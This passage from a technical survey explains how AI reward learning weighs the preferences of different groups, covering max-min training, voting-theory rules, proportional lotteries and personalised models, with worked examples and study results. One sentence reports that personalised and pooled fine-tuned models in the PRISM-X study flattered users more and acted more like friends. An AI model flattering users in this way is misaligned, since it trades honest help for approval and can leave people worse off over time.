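A group with an average of 0.7 thus gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.8. The rule returns to plain averaging once the groups' scores are nearly equal. The table shows the results for ranking answers to the world survey and to a survey of American demographic groups. Each cell gives the average group's score, then the worst-served group's.

| Survey and model | Lowest score | Average | Adaptive |
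|---|---|---|---|
| World, Gemma | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| World, Llama | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| World, Qwen | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.442, 0.429 |
| US, Gemma | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| US, Llama | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.499, 0.285 |
| US, Qwen | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.450, 0.230 |

Taking the lowest score helped the worst-served group in all six cases compared with averaging, but reduced the average in three. The adaptive rule had a higher average than the lowest-score rule in all six cases and a higher worst score in four.

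In five cases, the adaptive rule also achieved a higher average score than plain averaging. Plain averaging trains directly to maximize the average and should win if training works perfectly, so part of the adaptive rule's advantage may come from how training happened to go. The adaptive rule was not always best. In predicting what percentage of respondents chose each answer in the American survey, the smallest model averaged 0.823 with the lowest-score rule and 0.780 with the adaptive rule.

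Srewa and colleagues found that the adaptive rule, which protects the worst-served group, gave some other American groups lower scores than plain averaging did. The scores came from a model that predicts each group's survey answers, and nobody asked group members about the results. In the earlier study, Srewa and colleagues warn that the world survey may make agreement between groups unusually easy.

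### A small gain at a large cost

With Llama on the world survey, training on the lowest score instead of the average raised the worst-served country's score by 0.014 and lowered the average country's by 0.075. The max-min principle would approve of this trade, and of much worse ones. Imagine ten equally large groups and two policies:

| Policy | Score for each of nine groups | Score for the tenth group | Average |
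|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Max-min training chooses Y because 0.31 is more than 0.30. Nine groups lose more than half of what they had, while the tenth gains almost nothing. Y also makes the groups far more equal, but nearly all of that comes from the nine groups' losses.

A defender could reply that people who don't know which group they will belong to should guard against the worst outcome. That is persuasive if a low score means dangerous medical advice, but much less so if it means a slightly unwelcome writing style. In the second case, even a cautious person might accept a one in ten chance of losing 0.01 points for a nine in ten chance of gaining 0.5.

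Ramesh and colleagues propose a compromise that minimises

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst group's loss

When χ is 0, this is ordinary averaging, and when χ is 1, it is pure max-min. If χ is 0.5 and there are five groups, the worst-served group has 60% of the weight and the others have 10% each. For the scores above, the formula ranks X higher unless χ is above about 0.98. Putting even a little weight on the average therefore rules out the most extreme trades. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose χ, which determines how much the better-served groups can lose.

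### Whose score is lower

To use max-min training, a developer must be able to tell which group is worst off. But a group's comparisons determine its scores only up to a constant, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-group example, subtracting 1 from all the minority's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged, yet the max-min policy then writes A only 27% of the time instead of 50%. Subtracting 2.2 makes the minority look worse off whatever the policy does, so the policy always writes B. Mukherjee and colleagues assume a form of reward model that makes the groups' scores comparable, but a developer can't use the comparisons to test this assumption.

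Mukherjee and colleagues ran a test on chatbot conversations in which the minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority put 30% of its weight on helpfulness and 70% on harmlessness. They used two existing reward models for the scores and found that the majority had the lower average. This could mean that the policy served the majority worse, or only that the harmlessness model tends to give lower scores.

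If one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, the result of max-min training depends on which answer is scored 0. Suppose the minority chooses B almost 99% of the time, which doubles its score gap to 4.4, while the majority's gap stays at 2.2. If each group's less-liked answer scores 0, a model trained with max-min writes B only a third of the time, because even a few Bs give the minority a high average. If each group's favourite answer scores 0 instead, so that scores measure how far an answer falls short of what the group wanted, the model writes B two-thirds of the time. Both ways of scoring fit the same choices, but they change which group loses.

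*APPA* avoids arbitrary zero points by scoring how closely the model's answers match a group's survey responses, from 0 to 1. But two groups with equal scores may not be equally satisfied, since one may care much more about the remaining mismatch. A developer could also rescale each group's scores so that the group's lowest-rated answer gets 0 and its highest-rated gets 1. In the example, A and B would then be equally common under either choice of zero point, but a group with a mild preference would count as much as a group with an intense one.

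## Proportional representation in theory

Unlike max-min training, proportional rules tie a group's influence to its size, so a majority keeps most of its influence. Voting theorists have studied such rules for elections, and their work applies to reward models because training on people's choices already amounts to a voting rule, although not a proportional one.

### The voting rules behind training

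Borda count, a rule from the 18th century, gives an answer one point for every rival that a person ranks below it. With three answers, a person's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the log loss puts answers in the same order as Borda count. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every answer y,

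average share of people who prefer y to z = average of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where z runs over the answers in the comparisons. The left side is y's Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The right side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

As Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey, the proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, which limits the scores they can give. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2024 result for models whose score is a weighted sum of features. Even with optimal training, such a model can rank answer B above answer A when everybody prefers A, in which case everybody loses.

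Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A gets 1.3 points on average, B gets 1.2 and C gets 0.5. B has the most first choices, but A wins because everyone who doesn't rank it first ranks it second.

The result can also depend on which answers annotators compare. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, so A wins. The developer adds B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The majority now ranks A, B, B′ and the minority ranks B, B′, A. If an answer gets one point for each answer ranked below it, A averages 1.1 points and B averages 1.45. The policy switches to B, although nobody has changed their mind and the group weights are the same. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models routinely produce near-copies like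 this.

Nash learning would still result in A here. Without a KL penalty, its solution is an unbeatable policy, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, the lottery always selects it.

The maximal lottery mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The lottery gives each answer a one-third probability.

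### How 11% can get everything

With two answers and no KL penalty, a 51% majority always gets its preferred answer under both methods, because that answer has the higher Borda score and is the Condorcet winner. With more answers, a group can win without a majority. Kim and colleagues construct a population in which each group has its own favourite and its members split evenly over everything else. If there are ten such groups, one with 11% of the people, one with 9% and eight with 10% each, the largest group's favourite beats the smallest group's by 51% to 49% and each of the others by 50.5% to 49.5%. It wins under both methods, so 89% of people never get their first choice.

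A slight shift in the mix of people can overturn such close results, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible mixes. That would help a developer who knows that the annotators are unrepresentative but not by how much.

### Ten voters and five seats

The theory of proportional representation is clearest for committees. Each voter approves some candidates, and a rule fills a fixed number of seats. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) starts from the idea that if n voters fill k seats, every group of n/k voters deserves a representative. A committee provides justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate, at least one voter approves a member of the committee.

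With ten voters and five seats, n/k is two, so any two voters who agree on a candidate have a claim to one seat. Suppose six voters approve the same five candidates from party A, two approve both candidates from party B, and two approve both from party C. If the seats go to the candidates with the most approvals, party A takes all five. Justified representation rules that out because the party B pair and the party C pair must each have a representative.

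Justified representation would still allow a committee with one member from A and two each from B and C, which gives the six voters too few seats. Extended justified representation rules this out. For any whole number m, if a group of at least m × n/k voters agrees on at least m candidates, some member of the group must approve at least m of the winners. The six voters are now entitled to three seats, so the only possible split is three for A and one each for B and C. A proportional rule thus protects majorities and small groups from each other. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) notes that such a committee always exists and that a computer can find one efficiently.

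Satisfying one member of a group is enough to meet the guarantee. If two voters agree on a candidate, but the committee includes someone only the first voter approves, the second voter may have no approved candidate on it. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) makes this criticism and tries to protect each voter individually. Minority annotators who disagree with their own group face a similar problem when the group gains weight.

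AI developers sometimes choose something like a committee. For example, LM Arena publishes a ranking of language models, and a user might try the top three. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. A Bradley-Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top, the three that the 40% like least. In a second population with the same pairwise results, each person's favourite is among those three. No method that uses only the pooled results can distinguish a top three that serves everyone from one that leaves out 40% of people.

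The proposed remedy is to ask each user for several comparisons. The goal is to choose a top k so that no more than 1/k of users prefer any one excluded model to everything in it. The first population's top three fails this standard because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. The method provably comes within a constant factor of about 16 of the standard, and it did considerably better than that in tests based on LM Arena data.

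A set of reward functions is another kind of committee. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to summarise many people's rankings in k rankings. They show that the k rankings can always preserve, in proportion, how often each answer comes near the top, but can't always do the same for every pairwise preference. Pairwise calibrated rewards are designed to preserve those pairwise preferences approximately.

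When there is only one seat to fill (k = 1), these axioms require almost nothing, because a group must include all n voters to earn the seat. A model that has to give all its users the same answer could therefore satisfy every one of these axioms while always siding with the majority.

### Shares of probability

A model that gives one answer at a time can still represent groups proportionally by varying how often it gives each answer. The simplest proportional rule for choosing one winner is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives everyone that person's favourite. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that follows this rule writes A 60% of the time.

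Kim and colleagues build on this rule with two new axioms. They group people by their first choice for a given prompt, so the groups need not match any demographic trait. Let w be the share of people whose first choice is answer y.

The first axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires

probability of writing y ≥ α × w

for every answer. If α is 1, each group gets its full share, and if α is 0.5, no group gets less than half of it. The axiom looks only at first choices and ignores how people rank the rest.

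The second, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by lying. Whatever its members report, their favourite's probability can be at most

γ₁ × w + γ₂

where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1. A group can therefore be certain of getting its way only if it includes everyone.

Borda count fails this test in the earlier example. If the 45% who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops from 1.3 points to 0.85 and B wins outright. Maximal lotteries also fail. In Kim and colleagues' example, there are three groups of 42%, 25% and 33%, each with a different favourite and evenly split on the other two answers. The lottery always picks the first group's favourite. But if everyone in the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, majority preferences form a cycle, and the lottery picks the third group's own favourite about half the time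 instead of never.

The table also includes two older axioms, monotonicity and Pareto efficiency. A rule is monotonic if moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes the policy less likely to produce that answer. A rule is Pareto efficient if, whenever everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy produces the preferred answer at least as often.

| Rule | Works from pairwise data | Monotonic | Pareto efficient | Proportional | Limits manipulation |
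|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (RLHF) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random dictatorship satisfies both new axioms in full, with α and γ₁ equal to 1, but it needs people's favourites, which pairwise data doesn't reveal. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C, then B, A, C, and then C, A, B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. The figures are the same if two-thirds rank the answers A, B, C and one-third rank them C, B, A. Random dictatorship should choose B a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. A developer could ask annotators to pick their favourite from the whole list, but most existing datasets contain only pairs.

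### Bounding a group's share

Kim and colleagues' rule makes do with an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to B, and also prefers A to C. So the group can't be larger than the share of people who choose A in its worst comparison:

u(A) = lowest share that prefers A to any other answer

The policy then writes each answer with probability proportional to its u. In the example, u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. In the first population, B's fans and C's fans are each a third of the population, but each group gets its answer a quarter of the time. In the second, A's fans are two-thirds and get their answer half the time, while C's fans are a third and get theirs a quarter of the time. In both populations, no group gets less than three-quarters of its share.

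That figure is 1 divided by the sum of the u values, so a developer can calculate the guarantee from the data. With two answers and no ties, it is always 1, or exact proportionality. The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pairwise data can guarantee every population an α above 2/M, where M is the number of answers. If all pairs split evenly, the data don't favour any answer, yet half the population might share one favourite. With ten answers, that favourite would get a tenth of the probability, which is a fifth of the group's share of the population. Typical cases are better. The guarantee averaged 0.34 for simulated populations of 1,000 people with 20 answers.

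The protection against lying is also partial. In the worst case, a group with share w can lie to push its favourite's probability up to (1 + w)/2, so a 40% group might reach 70%. The bound is tighter when the favourite's u is small, and a group without a majority can't exceed 50% if its favourite loses at least one comparison.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule by definition. If 60% prefer A to B, A is the Condorcet winner, and a rule that always picks Condorcet winners never writes B. Kim and colleagues therefore add a dial, t, and make each probability proportional to

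u × exp(t × u)

When t is 0, this is the proportional rule. As t grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. For a 60/40 split, the policy produces A 60% of the time at t = 0, 80% at t = 5 and 92% at t = 10. A developer can use t to set how much a majority gives up, whereas standard training switches abruptly from one answer to the other at 50%.

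### Films, colours and writing styles

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on three tasks. One task was to name a favourite colour, with 1,000 simulated people choosing among ten. The other two used ordinary prompts, and GPT-4.1 simulated groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles.

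In the table, the win rate is measured against a random film or the untrained model. The last column gives the worst-served group's probability as a percentage of its proportional share.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0% |
| Films | Proportional rule | 59.9% | 49% |
| Colours | Direct Preference Optimization | 85.7% | 0% |
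| Colours | Proportional rule | 61.6% | 9% |
| Expertise | Direct Preference Optimization | 77.0% | 13% |
| Expertise | Proportional rule | 76.1% | 14% |
| Style | Direct Preference Optimization | 84.8% | 38% |
| Style | Proportional rule | 84.0% | 50% |

The film results show the tradeoff most clearly. RLHF and Nash learning recommend a popular film to everyone and give nothing to people with other favourites. The proportional rule gives every group at least about half its share, but its win rate is 18 points lower. Increasing the rule's adjustable parameter moved the results smoothly from one extreme to the other. By lying about its preferences, a group could raise its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with t at 1.

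The language model results are less convincing. On colours, at least one group still got only 9% of its share. The theoretical guarantee for similar simulated populations is much higher, so most of the shortfall probably arose in training. On expertise, the proportional rule made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues blame noise in GPT-4.1's classification of the answers and call the findings initial evidence. The win rates are averages over everyone, so they don't show how much of the loss fell on the largest group.

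### The price of a lottery

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and each person is fully satisfied by the answer they prefer and not at all by the other. Compared with always giving A, a proportional lottery, which gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, cuts the majority's average satisfaction from 100% to 60% and raises the minority's from 0 to 40%. The average across everyone falls from 60% to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%.

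If the majority's share is p, each of its members loses 1 − p, each minority member gains the same amount, and the average falls by (2p − 1)(1 − p).

| Majority's share | Loss per majority member | Gain per minority member | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49 points | 49 points | 1 point |
| 60% | 40 points | 40 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 25 points | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 10 points | 8 points |
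| 98% | 2 points | 2 points | 1.9 points |

Under a proportional lottery, each majority member's loss equals the minority's share of the population. Members of a 98% majority would lose 2 points, but could lose 50 under max-min training. The lottery lowers the population's average only slightly when the minority is tiny, or when the groups are nearly equal in size, because switching between them then changes the average little.

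*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) simulated many group decisions and found an average relative loss of 0.08 from using proportional rather than majority methods. Majority methods did better on total welfare in some settings, but proportional methods compared better as the welfare measure gave more weight to equality. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that the welfare lost to random dictatorship has no upper limit in general. For a given population, though, the loss is at most the average distance between individuals' preferences and the overall average, multiplied by how far apart the possible outcomes are. The loss is therefore small when people want similar things, which is also when a minority least needs random dictatorship.

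### A compromise that nobody ranks first

If we add a third answer, C, that everyone values at 0.8, the majority ranks the answers A, C, B and the minority ranks them B, C, A. C is nobody's favourite, so random dictatorship never selects it.

| Policy | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
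| Always C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Replacing the lottery with C is a Pareto improvement, since the majority gains 0.2 and the minority gains 0.4. A rule that is proportional to first choices can therefore leave the people it is meant to help worse off than they need to be. Kim and colleagues' rule does better than random dictatorship here, though somewhat by accident. It selects C two times in seven because it can't rule out that C is the favourite of up to 40% of people.

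Standard training doesn't select the compromise, C, either, because A has more Borda points (1.2 to 1.0) and is also the Condorcet winner. The rankings would be the same if everyone valued C at only 0.1, but then the lottery would be better than C for both groups. As with distortion, a developer who has only people's choices can't tell the two cases apart.

A rule that uses approvals could choose the compromise answer, C. *Fair mixing* (2017) describes a rule that gives each person control of an equal share of the probability, as in random dictatorship, but assigns that share to the most widely approved answer among those the person approves. If people approve any answer worth at least 0.8 to them, the majority approves A and C, the minority approves B and C, and all the probability goes to C. If the threshold is 0.9, each person approves only one answer and the result is again the 60/40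 lottery. Compared with always writing A, the majority still loses 0.2 under the compromise, half of what it loses under the lottery.

### More detail, more contradictions

A reward model can score C above A only if it represents them differently. Most reward models turn the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate a score from it, so answers with the same embedding get the same score. If a minority's favourite answer has the same embedding as one the minority dislikes, no group weight can make the model score the favourite higher.

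A more detailed embedding solves that problem but can expose another, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show. They split the reward model's log loss, beyond the minimum that even perfect predictions would have, into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and the loss in agreement comes from preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce.

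Their example is a cycle in which two-thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To match these figures, each option would have to score 0.69 more than the one it beats, so A would have to score 2.08 more than itself. An embedding that can't distinguish A from C hides this contradiction, but the model then wrongly predicts an even split between them. Separating all three options removes that error but exposes the contradiction.

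Dong and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a lower bound on the first part of the loss falls as the embedding gets richer, while a lower bound on the second part rises. They found the same pattern in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, for reward models and for Direct Preference Optimization. The total loss was often lowest when the embedding was moderately rich.

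The rise in total loss at high levels of detail probably reflects imperfect fitting. If a richer embedding contains everything in a coarser one, a model can give the extra detail no weight and reproduce the old scores, so with perfect fitting the total loss can't go up. In the circular example it doesn't change at all, because the best either model can do is predict 50% for every pair. It is safer to conclude that a better reward model will not remove disagreement between groups and may reveal more of it.

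Circular preferences are also a separate problem from unfairness to minorities. A 60/40 split between two answers involves no contradiction, because a score gap of about 0.41 reproduces it exactly. No agreement is lost, but a policy trained without a penalty never gives the answer that the 40% prefer.

### Correcting a sample or exceeding a share

Proportional axioms take the voters as given, which Dai and Fleisig identify as a difference between elections and reward learning. If the sample of voters is unrepresentative, even a perfectly proportional rule reproduces the sample's bias.

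Suppose everyone in the majority prefers A, everyone in the minority prefers B, and the minority makes up 40% of users but only 20% of annotators. A proportional lottery based on the raw data selects B 20% of the time. Counting each minority judgment about 2.7 times raises that to 40%. The majority's satisfaction falls from 80% to 60%, but the case for proportionality fully supports this correction because the 20 points came from the majority's excess share of the annotators.

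Raising the minority's weight to 50% would take another ten points from each majority member and give a 40% group as much influence as a 60% group. A proportional rule requires each group's influence to match its size, so it forbids both this and ignoring the minority.

Under standard training with no penalty, the same correction would have no effect on this pair of answers, because 40% of the weight is still below the tipping point. So a developer who wants a proportional result needs a different training rule as well as different weights.

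There may be other reasons to give a small group more than its share. In the college admissions example, low-income students are a fifth of the users, so proportionality would entitle them to information about the Pell Grant a fifth of the time. The argument for showing it more often is that they have much more at stake than everyone else.

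## When no group has to lose

Proportional rules divide a loss between groups, but sometimes no group has to lose. A group may be getting poor answers only because the model learned its preferences badly, or the model may be able to give different people different answers.

### Errors and conflicts

In the two-group example, a shared reward model that ranks A first agrees with 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's, and one that ranks B first does the reverse. The two accuracies sum to 100% either way, so no amount of data can raise one without lowering the other.

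Now suppose both groups prefer A nine times in ten, but the model has too little data and ranks B first. Its accuracy is 10% for each group. Correcting this estimation error raises accuracy to 90% for both, so neither group loses.

Most losses come from a mixture of error and conflict between groups. In Mukherjee and colleagues' mathematics test, training on the true scores helped both groups but left the majority far ahead. Conflict can also cause error. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that averaging contradictory judgments leaves accidental patterns in the scores, which a policy can exploit without satisfying anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes respond without having any preference, so some apparent conflicts are neither real conflict nor error.

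Better learning can't remove a real conflict, but information about the user can. If the reward model knows which group a user belongs to, it can fit a separate probability for each group, q₁ and q₂, and training minimises

w₁ × loss₁(q₁) + w₂ × loss₂(q₂)

Each term depends on only one of the probabilities, so the best fit is q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = p₂ for any positive weights. The majority gets A, the minority gets B, and raising the minority's weight no longer changes the majority's scores. In practice the groups still share the model's parameters and may compete for them, so upweighting the minority could hurt the majority even in a personalised model.

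### Specialists combined into one model

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, PAFO, to get the benefit of separate models without having to know a user's group once the model is in use. It works as follows:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons. The majority dominates the data, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Train a copy further on the minority's comparisons to make a minority specialist.
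3. For each training comparison, take the specialist for that user's group and record its margin, the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers.
4. Starting from the minority specialist, train a single model to reproduce these margins and to predict the original choices.

The last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A margin carries more information than a choice because it also shows how confident the specialist is. The final model receives the same information about each user as the original model, but no group label.

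The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly for the simulated users.

| Model | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 31.47 | 78.76 | 56.67 | 87.88 |
| Personalised baseline | 69.67 | 78.40 | 70.33 | 89.29 |
| PAFO | 74.47 | 78.72 | 75.00 | 91.06 |

PAFO raised accuracy for the minority by nearly five points on both datasets, compared with its own personalised baseline. The majority gained 1.8 points on Personal-LLM and 0.3 points on DSP. The DSP gain is small enough to be chance, so it is safest to conclude only that the majority didn't lose accuracy there. Simple upweighting lowered the majority's accuracy on DSP by two points.

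For the DSP minority, PAFO is 43 points more accurate than the ordinary model, and 38 of those points come from having information about the user. The design of the dataset explains why. Each user wants one of five styles, and the rejected answer is in one of the other four at random. Any fixed ranking of the styles is therefore right 100% of the time for users who want the first style, 75% for those who want the second, then 50%, 25% and 0%. The average over the five types of user is 50% for every ranking, so a shared model can only move accuracy from one type to another. The ranking that suits most people puts the minority's three styles last, which gives the minority an average of 25%. A personalised model could in principle reach 100% for everybody, but PAFO is more than 20 points short of that for both groups.

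Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method. When the final model learned only from the original model's margins, minority accuracy on DSP was 69.60%, no better than the baseline. When they replaced the margins with ordinary fine-tuning, both groups fell below the baseline on DSP. The gain therefore seems to depend on taking each group's margins from its own specialist.

The majority figure for DSP combines academic and business users, so a gain for one could hide a loss for the other. PAFO is also only a reward model. If a developer used its scores to train a policy that receives no information about the user, the conflict would return, because the policy would again have to give everyone the same answer.

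### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues work on the policy itself. Their system knows which groups a person belongs to, and the groups can overlap. If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning on each one. But a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to three groups and can receive only one answer at a time. Treating each combination as its own group would create up to 2^K learning problems for K groups, or 1,024 for ten groups, most of them with little data.

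Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. For each person, it forms a weighted mixture of all their groups' lotteries and asks the person to compare two answers. It then shifts each of those groups' lotteries towards the winning answer, and raises a group's weight if its lottery did better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

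Brodkey and colleagues prove a limit on how much any group could prefer a different lottery. With high probability, no fixed lottery's wins exceed its losses against the policy, as a share of comparisons within the group, by more than

8√x + 8x, where x = R × H / (T × p)

T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of the population, so about T × p comparisons come from the group. If the algorithm picks one answer in each pair from its current policy, R is the number of answers minus one. H grows slowly with the number of groups. A 2% group needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as a 20% group for the same guarantee.

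As this error shrinks, each group's distortion (its best achievable welfare divided by the welfare it gets) falls to at most the limit Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population, which is about 5 when η is 10. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it, the distortion approaches 1. If the labels carry no information about people's tastes, no method can guarantee a distortion below the general limit.

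The main experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise low, parents, and people who work from home. The researchers gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person in the training data and measured welfare with held-out people's ratings. They took the highest distortion of any group in each run and averaged it over runs.

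| Method | Mean worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 |
| Every coffee equally often | 1.12 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The worst-served group under Nash learning would have had about 28% more welfare from its best fixed lottery. Without group information, learning from people's choices was worse for that group than serving coffees at random, because it moved everyone towards the popular coffees. GLHF had the lowest distortion in all six groups, including the group of everyone (0.992, compared with 1.005 for Nash learning). Distortion can fall below 1 because different people can get different coffees.

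The study doesn't separately report results for younger men with more coffee expertise, who are closer to the majority. Welfare across the whole population rose by only about 1%, so these men could have lost slightly. The researchers also chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among possible chatbot answers. The formal guarantee doesn't help either, because with the experiment's numbers and 95% confidence, its limit for people aged 45 and over is about 2.5, while the difference between wins and losses can never exceed 1. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take more than a million comparisons for a single prompt.

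Overlap between groups can also hide losers. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, three equally common types of people all want A. One group contains the first and second types, and the other contains the second and third. If only the second type gets A, half of each group is satisfied, but only a third of the population is, because the second type counts towards both groups' averages.

### Judging answers by a group's own history

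*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes how a policy learns from rewards. Standard Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The personalized version takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average of past rewards for users with similar preferences, and divides by the standard deviation of those past rewards.

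Suppose two answers to a user's prompt earn rewards of 0.5 and 0.7. The standard method turns these into −1 and +1, and would do the same for 0.59 and 0.61. If rewards in the user's cluster have averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the new method gives +0.5 and +1.5. Both answers now count as better than usual for people like this user, and a smaller gap between their rewards would produce a smaller gap between their scores.

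The main test was to predict which of several films a person watched next from their profile and viewing history. With ten clusters based on age, gender and occupation, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, though it rose by only two points in another of the paper's comparisons. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Putting everybody in a single cluster gave 73.0% accuracy and a smaller gap of 10.1 points, so dividing people into clusters improved accuracy but did not by itself make it more equal. With 50 clusters, many of them tiny, the gap grew to 26.9 points.

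These results are about estimation error. Each prompt described the user, so the model never had to choose one film for two people. Wang and colleagues don't report each cluster's accuracy before and after, so the best-served cluster could have lost accuracy. On two writing tasks, an AI judge preferred the new method's answers in every cluster, but in one task the clusters were just star ratings of books.

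### What real users preferred

Most studies of personalisation use simulated people. For Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned two years later to try models trained on their own earlier ratings. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. All four started from small or medium-sized Llama models:

- a standard model with no extra training
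- a model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences together
- a model fine-tuned on the same data with a learned code for each person
- a model whose prompt described the user

After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the personalised fine-tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the standard one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. The difference between the personalised and pooled models was borderline statistically significant. After longer conversations, participants rated the personalised model 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one and would have paid about ten cents more a week for it. They rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than the standard one.

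A model trained on people from all over the world, with no information about who was asking, gave most of the benefit. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on people who want contradictory things did not reduce the benefit for individuals, and that shared preferences serve most users. That is encouraging for both majorities and minorities, but the result has other possible explanations. PRISM has only about 46 rated answers per person, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes. People also tend to return to the same topics, so the pooled model may have learned what suits the people who ask about them. The main results are averages over participants, so a small group could still have done worse.

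Both fine-tuned models also flattered users more and acted more like friends, and people rewarded them for it. So a group can prefer its new answers and still be worse off in the long run.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile. The simulated users produced nearly the same overall ranking of the four models but were poor at predicting individuals. They picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when they read that person's real conversations and 32% when they held their own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. In their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first-listed model best in 45% of trials and the last-listed model best in 7%. GPT-4o is an old model and better simulators may be more accurate, but these results are a reason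 not to treat simulated gains for a minority as evidence that its members would be satisfied.

### When the system doesn't know who is asking

Personalisation can hurt the majority if the system guesses people's groups wrongly. Suppose it guesses correctly for 90% of users in each group, and gives A to those it classes as majority members and B to the rest. Majority members then prefer the answer they get to the alternative 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the time, down from 90% with a shared model that always writes A. The minority's figure rises from 10% to 82%. The majority still loses something, but the trade-off is much better than any shared model offers.

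If the guesses are right less than 80% of the time, most of the people the system assigns to the minority come from the majority. A policy trained on those guesses with a weak penalty would give everyone A, and the minority would gain nothing. In Wang and colleagues' film test, replacing half of the cluster labels at random reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing three-quarters widened the gap between clusters to 18.7 points, a larger gap than the standard method produced.

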